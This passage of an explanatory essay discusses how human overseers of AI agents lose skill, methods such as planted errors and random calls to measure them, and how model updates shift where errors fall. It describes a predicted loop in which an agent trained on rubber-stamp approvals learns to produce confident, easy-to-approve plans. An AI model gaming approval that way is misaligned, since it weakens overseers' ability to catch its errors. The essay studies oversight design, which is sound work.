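If an AI rarely asks people to intervene, they may lose the skills that made their intervention useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens.

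Mitchell and colleagues add that approval without close reading could also make the AI worse. People who approve a long series of routine actions stop reading them closely. If developers treat those approvals as signs of good work and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident, simple plans that are easy to approve, which would lead people to check even less.

Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity, and programmers' reports that they struggle to pay attention. None of this research measures how much accuracy operators lose after months of rarely being called on. Mitchell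 and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential one, so it remains a prediction.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites two studies that come closer to measuring lost skill. One, from several medical centres, examined whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. The other examined how cockpit automation erodes airline pilots' fine control of an aircraft. The colonoscopy study was observational, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from other changes at the same time. Both studies concern people who used automation regularly, and someone whom an AI calls twice a month might lose skill faster or slower.

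Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect oversight to be difficult, but it doesn't establish that people's skills will keep declining. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but note that people rarely study explanations in detail and that better displays can't cure fatigue.

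An observer who loses skill could also be called less often, and so get even less practice. If the bridge observer's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a call that carries a 5-point penalty goes from a net gain of 3.8 points to a net loss of 0.8. A system that tracks the observer's accuracy correctly will then stop calling, and the observer will get no practice. The estimated value of a call should therefore sometimes include the practice it provides, even if the call does nothing for the current case.

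Supervisors can also get practice outside real calls. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks and take breaks. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output. If a supervisor catches 45 of 50 planted errors in January but only 35 of 50 in June, the system should lower its estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, and the supervisor may need more practice. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse this monitoring to judge staff.

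They also recommend having people record their own view before seeing the AI's. This didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest it might still help preserve doctors' skills.

### When an update moves the errors

A new version of the AI can immediately make old estimates wrong, even if it is better than the version it replaces. Suppose a robot works equally often in dusty and flooded tunnels, and its operator makes the right choice 85% of the time in both.

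| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone, dusty tunnels | 60% | 95% |
| Robot alone, flooded tunnels | 95% | 70% |
| Robot alone, overall | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Calls only from dusty tunnels | 90% | 77.5% |
| Calls only from flooded tunnels | 72.5% | 90% |

The old version did best when it called for help from dusty tunnels. If the designer installs the new version and keeps that rule, success falls from 90% to 77.5%, which is worse than never calling. This happens because the robot calls from dusty tunnels, where it no longer needs help, and acts alone in the tunnels where it does need help.

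The operator's expectations can also become outdated. Someone who has learned to distrust the robot in dust may keep overriding its choices after an update has made them correct. After a large update, a designer may therefore need to measure both the operator's accuracy and the AI's again.

Part of this work is easy if the designer has kept past cases with known answers. The designer can run the new version on them to see where it now makes mistakes, then compare those mistakes with the answers people gave at the time. This works less well if people saw the old version's advice before answering, or if the records don't show how a different choice would have turned out. Random calls can then provide fresh evidence, and the designer can make them more often in the weeks after an update.

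A system can also keep learning while it is in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that learns in this way whether to act alone and which of several people to consult. On noisy photographs with labels from three groups of people, it was more accurate than the comparison method. But the groups' skill stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show how quickly the method would recover from a sudden change.

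In an interview with Michigan Law, Price calls for monitoring the human and the AI together over time. In the tunnel example, a test of the robot alone would show a five-point improvement from the update, and only a test of the robot with its operator would show the 12.5-point loss.
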